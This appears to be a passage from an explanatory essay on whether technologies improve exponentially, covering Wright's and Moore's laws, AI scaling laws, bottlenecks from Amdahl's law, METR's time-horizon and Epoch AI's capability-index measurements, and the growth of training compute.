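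Robots are manufactured goods, so Wright's law should apply to them as long as orders keep multiplying. It also applies to the chips that run AI. It has little bearing on AI models themselves, because developers can copy a trained model for almost nothing and learn nothing by doing so.

### Scaling laws

Scaling laws for AI have the same form as Wright's law, with training compute in place of cumulative production. A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, provided that developers also enlarge the model and its training data. Each doubling of compute therefore cuts the loss by about 3.4 percent, and halving the loss takes twenty doublings, or about a million times as much compute.

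If compute doubles every six months, the loss halves in ten years. If compute doubles every two years, halving the loss takes 40 years. If developers use the same amount of compute for every new model, the loss stops falling unless they find better methods. Later scaling laws add a floor below which the loss cannot fall. Loss is only a rough guide to usefulness, since a small reduction can accompany a large gain in what a model can do.

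Steady gains on such a curve need inputs that keep multiplying. AI developers have managed this so far by spending more and buying better chips. Robot developers may find it harder to multiply their training data, because each trial with a physical robot takes time and wears out parts.

### Chips, systems and adopters

The computer scientists Peter Denning and Ted Lewis argue that computing could keep multiplying its inputs and its performance at the same time because growth reinforces itself at three levels.

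One explanation for why computing performance compounds is that chips consist of huge numbers of nearly identical parts that engineers can make smaller. As the parts shrink, more fit on a chip, and twice as many parts can carry out about twice as many steps per second, which doubles the computer's performance. No known engineering could improve cars this much, since six doublings of fuel economy from 25 miles per gallon would mean about 1,600 miles per gallon.

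The second level is the whole computer. Faster chips achieve little if memory, communications or cooling hold them back, so designers have to find and remove each bottleneck in turn. They succeeded for decades. The speed of the fastest computer doubled every 18 months on average, from about 3 million calculations a second in 1965 to about 34 quadrillion in 2015.

The third level is the users. If each user persuades others to join at a constant rate *a*, the number of users *n* grows according to dn/dt = an, which is exponential. Once most potential users have joined, few remain to persuade, and their number levels off in an S-curve. Sales to new users pay for the next generation of chip factories, whose cost doubles about every four years. This loop can't run forever, because chip sales were about 0.6 percent of world output in 2024 and would exceed all of it in about 40 years if they doubled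 every four years.

Pooled data show that technologies outside computing have also improved roughly exponentially. Nagy and colleagues found that information technologies improved faster than others but followed the same kind of curve, and all 28 domains that Magee and colleagues studied improved nearly exponentially. Doyne Farmer, who worked on the 62-technology study, called Moore's law "a much more general thing" in Scientific American's *Moore's Law Found to Apply to Evolution of Technologies Beyond Transistors* (2013). The pooled data probably include too many successes to prove that most technologies improve exponentially, but the examples of beer and aluminium are enough to refute Denning and Lewis's conclusion that exponential growth seems to be unique to computing and information technology.

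The account works better as an explanation of why computing improved so fast. Even then, the third level isn't specific to computing, because the same S-curve describes the spread of refrigerators. The curve also predicts the number of users, not the quality of the product.

AI benefits from all three levels because it runs on the same chips and reaches users over the internet. A robot benefits through its computer, but its body doesn't improve by shrinking as transistors do, since an arm built at half the size lifts less.

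*Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) offers an explanation that covers technologies that improve slowly as well as those that improve quickly. Inventors make new ideas by combining existing ones, so the stock of ideas grows roughly in proportion to its size. How much a technology gains from this stock depends on how its parts interact and how its performance changes with scale. This resembles Kurzweil's model of knowledge and computing power, but it allows motors and chips to improve at different rates.

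### New technologies, shared targets and rivals

In Kurzweil's succession of S-curves, the long-run trend depends on how soon each new technology replaces the last. Suppose each technology can improve a hundredfold before it reaches its limit. If performance doubles every two years, it reaches that limit in about 13 years. The trend continues unbroken if the next technology is ready by then, but if it arrives 20 years after the previous one did, the average doubling time rises to three years.

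Engineers have sometimes been too quick to declare a limit. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* cites Clayton Christensen, who found that performance levelled off at particular firms but not across the industry, and Rebecca Henderson, who found that an apparent limit in the optical equipment used to print chips did not last. But processor clock speeds did level off, and the switch to several cores only partly replaced the lost gains. When one technology levels off, a successor is likely to arrive sooner in AI than in robot hardware, because developers can try a new model design on existing chips, while a new kind of battery or motor may need new factories.

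Shared targets help successor technologies arrive on time. From the 1990s until 2016, the chip industry published roadmaps that listed what its suppliers would have to deliver and when. A maker of chip-printing equipment could then invest years ahead, expecting the necessary materials and design software to be ready too. Denning and Lewis find this explanation of Moore's law incomplete, since an industry also needs a technical way to reach its targets. Robots do too many different jobs for one number to serve as a shared target the way transistor density did for chips.

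Competition also drives improvement, because a firm that falls behind its rivals may lose customers and an army may lose a war. But it mainly increases effort, and the results depend on the technology. Two world wars and the Cold War gave armies strong reasons to build longer-ranged guns, yet artillery range doubled only every 55 years.

### Designs with many interacting parts

*The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) explains differences in how fast technologies improve by how many components an inventor has to change at once. In the paper's model, a technology consists of many components, each with its own cost. An inventor picks one at random and tries a new version, which also changes the costs of the components that depend on it. The inventor keeps the change only if the total cost of the affected components falls.

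If every component is independent, the chance of improving one falls in proportion to its cost. For example, about one attempt in ten improves a component whose cost is a tenth of its original maximum. Each success still halves the cost on average, but successes become rarer, so the cost follows a power law like Wright's. If each change affects *d* components, all of their new costs have to be low at the same time, and improvement is much slower. The table shows the long-run results when low costs are no harder to find than high ones.

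| Components affected by each change | Fall in cost per doubling of attempts | Increase in attempts needed for a tenfold fall in cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10-fold |
| 3 | 21% | 1,000-fold |
| 10 | 7% | 10-billion-fold |

The long-run rate of improvement depends on how strongly a technology's components interact, not on how many there are. When some components interact more than others, the slowest to improve comes to dominate the total cost and determines the overall rate. If there is only one such component, the technology goes for long periods without improving and then improves suddenly.

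The middle row matches the 20 percent typical of Wright's law, but this is weak support because many values of *d* would match some technology. McNerney and colleagues tested their formulas mainly against simulations. Real engineers also do better than random search, and they can reduce the interactions between parts by designing standard connections.

The theory still suggests why robot bodies might improve slowly. A bigger battery adds weight, which requires stronger motors and a stiffer frame, and these use more power. The theory fits AI less well, because training adjusts all of a model's internal numbers together in a direction that reduces its errors.

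### Physical limits

The spacing of silicon atoms would stop components from shrinking before they reached the quantum limit that Denning and Lewis cite. That limit is the Compton wavelength of the electron, which is about a hundredth of the distance between neighbouring silicon atoms. According to the calculation they cite, components could keep shrinking until about 2036, when they would approach this limit.

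Computing is still far from the physical limit on its energy efficiency. At room temperature, erasing one bit of information takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, and ordinary chips use thousands of times as much. Robots are closer to some of their limits. A large electric motor already turns about 95 percent of its electricity into motion, so its efficiency can rise by only about a twentieth. Lifting a 20-kilogram box by one metre takes at least 196 joules, and better software can't reduce that minimum.

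### Rising research effort

Progress can also require more research effort long before it reaches a physical limit. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) treat the growth rate of a technology as the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity. If productivity were constant, a fixed number of researchers could sustain exponential growth forever.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates the effective number of researchers behind Moore's law by dividing total research spending at 30 chipmakers and 11 equipment makers by the wages of highly educated workers. That number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Transistor counts kept doubling every two years, so research productivity fell 18-fold, or about 6.8 percent a year.

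On these figures, each doubling took about 14 percent more research than the one before. If the industry had kept its 1971 workforce, and if the difficulty of each doubling depended only on how many had come before, it would have achieved about ten doublings by 2014 instead of 21 or 22. Chips would have improved about 1,100-fold instead of 3-million-fold.

The size of the decline depends on which research is counted. Bloom and colleagues' estimates range from 8-fold to 352-fold, and the highest count only research by Intel, or by Intel and its rival AMD. Intel was a tiny company in 1971, so those figures mostly reflect its growth. The pattern also appears outside chips. Research to improve corn seed rose 23-fold between 1969 and 2009, while crop yields grew at a stable or falling percentage rate.

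Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, object that the result depends on the definition of an idea. If an idea raises the transistor count by a fixed percentage, productivity fell 18-fold. If it adds a fixed number of transistors, productivity rose about 64,000-fold. They also show that the 18-fold figure is fragile:

- Counting only research related to semiconductors reduces it to 8.
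- If half of that research was for products other than processors, it falls to 4.
- If the most talented researchers left for software companies, it could fall to 1.
- If ageing firms became half as effective, it could fall to one-half.

Guzey and colleagues offer this only as a demonstration and think it implausible that the required number of researchers stayed constant. Bloom and colleagues reply that they study exponential growth, which did require much more effort. That reply is convincing for anyone forecasting a percentage growth rate, because the forecast doesn't depend on how an idea is defined. It also doesn't matter much to the forecast whether ideas became harder to find or firms became slower, because more effort is needed either way.

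A newer study, *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026), disputes the cause. It found that American firms' patents per unit of research spending rose over 45 years, but that the firms grew more slowly for a given growth in patents. A count of patents doesn't measure how much each one improves a product, so this result is compatible with a rising cost per doubling.

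### AI that does AI research

AI could change this balance by doing the work of researchers. Each improvement that makes AI better at research could then lead to further improvements. If each round of improvement makes possible another 80 percent as large, the later rounds shrink to 0.8, 0.64 and 0.51 of the first, and so on, and all the rounds together add up to only five times the first. If each round makes possible another at least as large, the process sustains itself.

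*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes capability gains, which make each automated researcher better, from efficiency gains, which let the same chips run more automated researchers. Efficiency gains therefore have the same effect as population growth in an economy. In the paper's model, capability gains alone can't sustain exponential progress, for the same reason that a fixed number of human researchers can't.

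*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists four other inputs the loop may run short of: human labour, computing power for experiments, computing power for training, and data. If AI can do only part of the research, perhaps because it lacks a good researcher's judgement about which problems to work on, extra AI workers add less and less, and the work left to humans limits the speed of progress. Robot developers face a further constraint because they also have to build and test hardware.

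### The slowest component

In 1967 Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, worked out how far one unimproved part can hold back a whole system. If a fraction *p* of the work gets no faster and the rest gets *s* times faster, the whole job speeds up by

1/(p + (1 − p)/s).

Even if *s* is infinite, the gain can't exceed 1/p. For example, suppose a robot packs a box in 60 seconds, spending 54 computing and 6 moving. Its computer doubles in speed every two years, but its arm never gets faster.

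| Years | Computing (seconds) | Moving (seconds) | Total (seconds) | Gain in speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54 | 6 | 60 | – |
| 2 | 27 | 6 | 33 | 1.8-fold |
| 4 | 13.5 | 6 | 19.5 | 3.1-fold |
| 10 | 1.7 | 6 | 7.7 | 7.8-fold |
| 20 | 0.05 | 6 | 6.05 | 9.9-fold |

In the first two years, the computer's speed doubles and the robot's speed nearly doubles. In the second decade, the computer becomes another 32 times faster, but the robot becomes only 27 percent faster. As with an S-curve, the early years show little sign of the limit.

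Engineers can get around such a limit by working on the arm once it becomes the bottleneck. John Gustafson pointed out in 1988 that people with faster computers often take on larger problems instead of finishing the old ones sooner. The robot could likewise use its spare computing power to pack items that are more awkward, although each one would still take at least six seconds to move.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies Amdahl's law to people who work with AI, treating the unfamiliar part of a task as the fraction that still needs human effort. The argument's strength depends on whether that fraction stays fixed. If better models can handle unfamiliar work, the fraction falls and the maximum speedup rises.

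Economists make the same argument about whole economies and call the slow parts weak links. If software accounts for 2 percent of output and tasks can't replace one another, unlimited free software would make the economy only about 2 percent richer. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of computers that invert matrices at great speed while people still decide which matrix to invert. Jones expects growth to accelerate only after automation has removed the vast majority of the weak links. Past automation helped because it moved work from people to machines that were improving faster. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) estimates that machines' productivity has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of people doing comparable tasks.

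Physical work may be the hardest bottleneck to remove. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) considers an economy with unlimited computing power and finds that human labour remains necessary if at least one essential physical task is impossible to automate. The paper assumes that such tasks may exist but doesn't show that they do. If every task can be automated, even at great expense, people keep some of the work only while computing power is limited.

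## Benchmark measurements of AI capability over time

AI capability has no natural unit comparable to the number of transistors on a chip. Researchers usually measure it with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, and report the percentage that a model gets right. A percentage can't exceed 100, so it can't grow exponentially for long, and the best models reach the top of most new benchmarks within a few years or even months. To track longer trends, researchers widely use two measures that can keep rising, the time horizon from the research group METR and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from Epoch AI.

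### How METR computes a time horizon

METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models. It ranks tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and tests how long a task can be before a model starts to fail. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do timed attempts at the tasks, and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. Where it has no usable timings, it uses estimates. Each model then attempts every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.

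For each model, METR fits a curve to the results. If a task takes a person time *t*, the model's chance of success is

1/(1 + (t/h)^β).

The chance of success, plotted against the logarithm of task length, is a logistic curve that falls from nearly 1 for very short tasks to nearly 0 for very long ones. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

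The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's first time horizons for Claude Opus 4.5 of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 percent success and 27 minutes at 80 percent. The first is 10.7 times the second, so the curve's slope, β, is ln 4/ln 10.7, or about 0.58. The curve then predicts success on 71 percent of one-hour tasks, 43 percent of eight-hour tasks and 22 percent of forty-hour tasks. Because the slope is so shallow, the horizon depends heavily on the required success rate, and at 99 percent the formula gives seven seconds. METR doesn't publish 99 percent horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and a few faulty ones would ruin the result.

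A two-hour horizon means that a model is estimated to succeed about half the time on tasks that take people two hours. The model itself usually finishes several times faster than a person. Its success rate also varies between tasks of similar length. When GPT-5 had an estimated horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, it always succeeded on about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours long, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for people who are new to the project, and someone who already knew the code would often be faster.

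### Doubling times in Time Horizon 1.1

METR's first measurements, from March 2025, showed that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31.

| Models included | Doubling time, first version | Doubling time, version 1.1 | Growth per year, version 1.1 |
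|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days (107 to 161) | 6.9-fold |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

METR didn't retest the oldest models, so the first row for version 1.1 reuses their old scores.

All three rows describe the same record, which bends upward on a logarithmic plot. A forecaster who starts the trend in 2024 instead of 2019 gets nearly five times as much growth per year. Changing the tasks also changes the trend. The doubling time measured from 2023 fell by a fifth between versions of the benchmark because the new tasks lowered the estimates for two GPT-4 models by 35 and 57 percent and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55 percent.

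The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* compares METR's chart with Moore's law. Even the slowest of these doubling rates is almost four times as fast as a doubling every two years. However, METR's record is much shorter, covering about 13 doublings in under seven years, while transistor counts doubled about 26 times between 1971 and 2024.

### Running out of long tasks

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. By early 2026 the best models were failing too few tasks for this. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the length of the others. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or longer.

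The effect shows in the intervals that METR publishes with its estimates.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
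| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The first four rows date from January 2026. In March METR corrected an error in its curve fitting, which lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20 percent.

Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the interval for Opus 4.6 was too wide to show whether progress had sped up that winter. He quoted David Rein of METR: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In May, METR added a notice that its suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

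Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's updated results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, using some tasks far longer than any in the old suite. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. That rate, roughly tenfold a year, lies between the rates Time Horizon 1.1 gave when measured from 2023 and from 2024, so the new tasks didn't reveal a slowdown that the old suite had missed.

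METR's tests revealed a weakness in work that calls for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports two of the results. METR's staff found none of the AI evaluations that models designed useful, and models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. A long time horizon on tasks that a program can mark is therefore weak evidence of ability on equally long tasks that a program can't mark.

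How long a task takes a person is an imperfect guide to how hard it is for AI, even within programming. In April 2026, when the longest published time horizon was still 12 hours, METR reported that AI agents had reimplemented a 16,000-line program, which would take a person weeks.

### How far the estimates could be wrong

In March 2026 METR published a note on its modelling assumptions. The main alternatives it tried, mostly on Opus 4.6, changed the results as follows.

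| Source of uncertainty | Effect on the 50% horizon | Effect on the 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks happen to be in the suite | Often a factor of two either way | Not given separately |
| Shape of the success curve | Up to 35% lower | Up to 100% higher |
| Errors in task lengths | Perhaps 30% lower, with 0 to 60% possible | Perhaps 20% higher, with 0 to 50% possible |
| Leaving out publicly available tasks | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, little change for most models | Lower for most recent models |

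Better results can lower a model's estimated time horizon. When METR's analyst changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The logistic formula predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so a few careless failures there make the fitted slope shallower, and the curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. The suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours to constrain the other end of the curve.

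Task lengths are also uncertain. About 80 percent of individual timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and about 80 percent of estimates fall within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest are likely to be there partly because their lengths were overestimated, which inflates the time horizons of the models that can do them.

Most of these corrections would lower the 50% horizons of the newest models more than those of older ones, so they would also slow the measured growth, though not by much. The horizon doubled about every 4.5 months between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6. If the true figure for Opus 4.6 was 6 hours instead of 12, it doubled every 5.2 months. Growth this fast can still be clear despite large errors in any one point, but the same errors make the data useless for detecting a change of pace over a few months.

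Other critics object to the test itself. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed a small, biased sample of people. METR had already listed many of the differences from real work: a program can score every task, no task involves other people or agents, and mistakes usually have minor consequences. Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a model that fails half the time isn't reliable, and that the chart covers only software. On reliability, METR replies that 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so it expects a similar trend at higher thresholds. This reply addresses only the growth rate, and people who need 99% reliability still have no measurement to use.

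METR has found exponential trends in other domains similar to the one in software, but at very different levels. Results on ordinary work also differ greatly from those on the chart. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46 percent of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

### Does each doubling mean the same thing?

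METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time the task takes a human, so going from 3 minutes to 30 would add as much difficulty as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) tested this assumption in October with METR's data on 26 models. It replaced the straight line with a flexible curve shared by all the models, and in one version also estimated a separate difficulty for every task.

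They found that difficulty barely rises between tasks of about 2 minutes and tasks of about 30 minutes, and is close to METR's straight line elsewhere. A model that gets past the 2-minute tasks can soon do most of the 30-minute ones. About three of the eight doublings between GPT-4 and Claude Mythos Preview fell in this flat stretch. Those three represent less progress than the chart suggests, and the later ones represent more.

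Nguyen and Fithian tested their curves on groups of tasks left out of the fitting. Their estimates beat a version of METR's method on all 12 measures of accuracy, mostly because of better predictions for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. The two methods nearly agreed for the strongest models. Nguyen and Fithian also found that a model's repeated attempts at a task all succeeded or all failed in 83 percent of cases, compared with about 60 percent if the attempts had been independent. Gaining much more information therefore requires adding tasks rather than rerunning the same ones.

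The statistical model gives each AI a unitless ability score, then converts it into minutes. After rescaling, these scores matched the logarithms of METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than the new horizons did. METR's chart may therefore track ability well even where its estimates in minutes are poor. But if the chart records ability, its exponential trend comes from the conversion into human time.

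The reanalysis doesn't overturn the observed growth, which Nguyen and Fithian say they don't challenge. They warn about extrapolating it, because difficulty may not keep rising in the same way for tasks that take weeks or months. If difficulty again rose little with task length, horizons would jump with little change in ability, and if it rose steeply, horizons would stall while models kept improving.

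### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI does without human time. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind it, using 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Each model *m* has a capability C, and each benchmark *b* has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability C equals a benchmark's difficulty D scores 50 percent. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known scores at once.

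When two benchmarks have some models in common, all the models tested on either one can be placed on a single scale. Suppose that both benchmarks have a slope of 1, and that model A scores 50 percent on the easy one and 12 percent on the hard one. The hard benchmark must then be about two units more difficult. If model B scores 50 percent on the hard benchmark, it is about two units more capable than A, even if it was never tested on the easy one. This method can place a 2026 model on the same scale as a 2022 model that would have scored zero on every test now in use.

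The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 100 to every capability and difficulty would fit the scores equally well, and so would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by assigning a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1 to one benchmark, WinoGrande. The published index uses different numbers, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but this does not mean that GPT-5 is 15 percent more capable.

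The best models rose almost linearly on the index, by about 0.55 of the original units a year. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a gain of 0.55 multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 1.7. A best score of 50 percent would rise to 63 percent after one year, 75 percent after two and 84 percent after three. Linear growth in the index is therefore compatible with scores that level off on any fixed test, and it does not require any countable quantity to double.

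The ECI gives an exponential only when it is linked to another quantity. Ho and colleagues found that capability tracked the logarithm of METR's time horizon fairly well, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit). Their formula for the horizon in minutes is e^(3.69C − 4.58), so a gain of 0.55 units a year corresponds to a doubling about every four months. They extended the line to a capability of 4.4 in October 2028. The same line gives about 3.35 for November 2026, which the formula converts to roughly 40 hours. On METR's new suite, GPT-6 Astra's horizon was about a working week. The agreement is partly luck, because the figures are rounded and the tasks changed, but the forecast was a year old and involved a sevenfold rise in the horizon.

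### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress had sped up on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a fixed date. To compare the curves, they fitted each one to the data up to a cutoff date, checked its predictions for up to six months after that date, and repeated the test with later cutoffs.

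Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023. Two straight lines described the data best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in many written steps before they answer. Reasoning models first appeared in late 2024 and brought an immediate jump, followed by progress two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and its data included only about a year of results from before reasoning models.

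Two lines with different slopes describe a single change of pace, whereas the growth rate in Kurzweil's double exponential keeps rising. Several steadily accelerating curves did almost as well in the test as the two lines, so the data can't yet show whether the pace changed once or is still increasing. The three measures that sped up also rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer and developers can train models on huge numbers of checked attempts.

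The test is stronger evidence than a visible bend in a chart. Ho and colleagues had earlier looked for a break in the ECI data and found that the pace of progress nearly doubled around April 2024. But when they ran their method on artificial data with no acceleration, it wrongly detected one 38 percent of the time.

A second possible acceleration is more recent. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used the company's internal data, including results for unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports the main finding, that Anthropic's own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding 19 months, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR cautioned that the earlier period may have been unusually slow and that the index covers tasks that are easy to check.

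Outsiders can't repeat the analysis because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thought the report was "missing too much". The public record is less clear. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the acceleration but concedes that results from public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos with no other change of pace. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, adds that much of Anthropic's public gain came from catching up with its rivals, which a company can do without the best models anywhere improving faster.

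### The plateau hypothesis

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) instead interpret the same data as the middle of an S-curve. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, they fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models released up to November 2025. The curve put the inflection point, after which growth slows, on 6 June 2025. METR had said any such point was far in the future.

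The S-curve matched the horizons much more closely than METR's exponential, with about a twelfth of the squared error. The comparison favours the S-curve because Ge and colleagues measured errors in raw time, so the few most recent models almost entirely determine the result. METR fits the logarithms of the horizons, so a twofold error counts the same at two minutes as at two hours. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison wasn't fair and said they aimed to show how fragile the exponential forecast was.

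They also offered a reason to expect a plateau. In their second model, a system's horizon is its basic ability multiplied by a boost from reasoning, and each follows its own S-curve. The model placed the inflection point for basic ability in November 2024 and for reasoning in June 2026. They proved that when several staggered S-curves are multiplied, the product first grows exponentially, then more slowly as each part flattens, and levels off after the last. Kurzweil also described a chain of S-curves, but the emphasis here is that growth stops unless someone supplies another breakthrough as large as reasoning.

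Later models did not match either forecast. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. Leading models had horizons of about 1.5 to 2.3 hours in the spring and summer of 2025, so the first curve implies a ceiling of roughly 3 to 5 hours. Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours in the month the paper was published, and even the lower end of the interval for Mythos Preview is 8.5 hours.

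The second model stayed close to METR's trend for longer, until about July 2026. Extending the best score in their data at the 196-day doubling rate gives about six hours for that month. In the model, reasoning was then just past half its ceiling, leaving room for perhaps one more doubling, to about 13 hours. By November, METR's figure for GPT-6 Astra was around 40 hours.

The failure doesn't rule out a later plateau. METR rejects logistic fits because early data barely constrain the ceiling, and that objection applies equally to a ceiling far above current models. A milder forecast could also still prove correct. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, put growth at about tenfold a year and predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reasoning training made up a large share of computing costs. The 3.6-month doubling time reported in November still amounts to tenfold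 growth a year.

### "5000 times more capable"

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) project in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that by 2030 AI will be roughly 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4 and 200 times more capable than GPT-5. They extended METR's 80% time horizons for 2019 to 2025 using a doubling time of about seven months. The arithmetic is sound, because a 5,000-fold rise is 12.3 doublings, which at that rate take a little over seven years, from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to 2030.

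The 5,000-fold increase is in the length of software task that a model completes four times out of five. The Decoder reported a length of 27 minutes for Opus 4.5, about the same as for older models, so GPT-5's was probably similar. Two hundred times 27 minutes is 90 hours, or a little over two working weeks. Under the projection, an AI could therefore usually finish a well-specified two-week programming job, whereas GPT-4 could usually finish a one-minute one.

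Naam gives a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon, so a 5,000-fold increase in the horizon is about 60 points. A rise from roughly 125 points for GPT-4 to 185 is an increase of about half. Neither ratio measures how much more capable the later model is. In particular, a horizon 5,000 times as long does not mean that the AI is 5,000 times as intelligent, makes a five-thousandth as many mistakes or does 5,000 times as much useful work. O'Neill and colleagues also note that the trend may not apply to real-world tasks.

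The number already looks low as a forecast of the benchmark. At a seven-month doubling time, the 80% horizon should have been about 40 minutes in the spring of 2026, whereas Naam puts Claude Mythos Preview at 4 hours. But with the 131-day doubling time from 2023, the rise over the same period would be a millionfold instead of 5,000-fold, and the two-week job would become one of about nine working years.

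## Spending, chips and algorithms behind the AI trend

AI developers improve their models by spending more money, buying chips that do more arithmetic per dollar, and finding algorithms that need less arithmetic for the same result. Moore's law applies only to the chips. The three contributions multiply, so they are easiest to compare by counting doublings, which can be added together. If spending doubles every year and arithmetic per dollar doubles every two years, computing power doubles one and a half times a year.

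### A year's growth in training compute

According to Epoch AI, training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (90 percent interval, fourfold to sixfold), which means it doubles about every five months. Transistor counts take more than four and a half years to grow fivefold.

Developers can raise training compute with better chips, more chips or longer training runs. Epoch AI found that the speed of the leading AI supercomputers grew about 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and 2025. *AI supercomputers double their performance every 9 months*, a Superintelligence newsletter item on that study, reports that the number of chips in them grew 1.6-fold a year, which implies that the speed of each chip also grew about 1.6-fold a year. The annual growth factor for training compute was twice that for supercomputer speed.

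Suppose a developer trains a model on 100,000 chips for 60 days. A year later it trains the next model for 120 days on 160,000 chips, each 1.6 times as fast.

| Change | Factor | Doublings | Share of the growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better chips | 1.6 | 0.7 | 29% |
| More chips | 1.6 | 0.7 | 29% |
| Longer run | 2 | 1 | 42% |
| Total | 5.1 | 2.4 | 100% |

The factor for longer runs is the growth that the other two factors don't explain. It overstates how much longer runs have become because it also includes the effects of developers keeping their chips busier, giving a larger share of their machines to one run, and calculating with shorter, less precise numbers.

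Most of these gains are temporary. Halving the length of the numbers a chip processes roughly doubles its speed, but a 16-bit number can be halved only four times before it is a single bit. If training runs started at 60 days and doubled in length every year, they would take 480 days after three years, and better chips and methods would probably make a model obsolete before its training finished. If developers exhausted these gains and found no replacement, training compute would double about every nine months instead of every five.

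### How much of the growth is Moore's law

The performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months, while their cost doubled every 13 months, according to Epoch AI. Performance per dollar therefore doubled about every 29 months, a little slower than Moore's law and close to the 30 months that Epoch AI found for graphics processors up to 2021. Rising spending accounted for about 70 percent of the doublings in performance.

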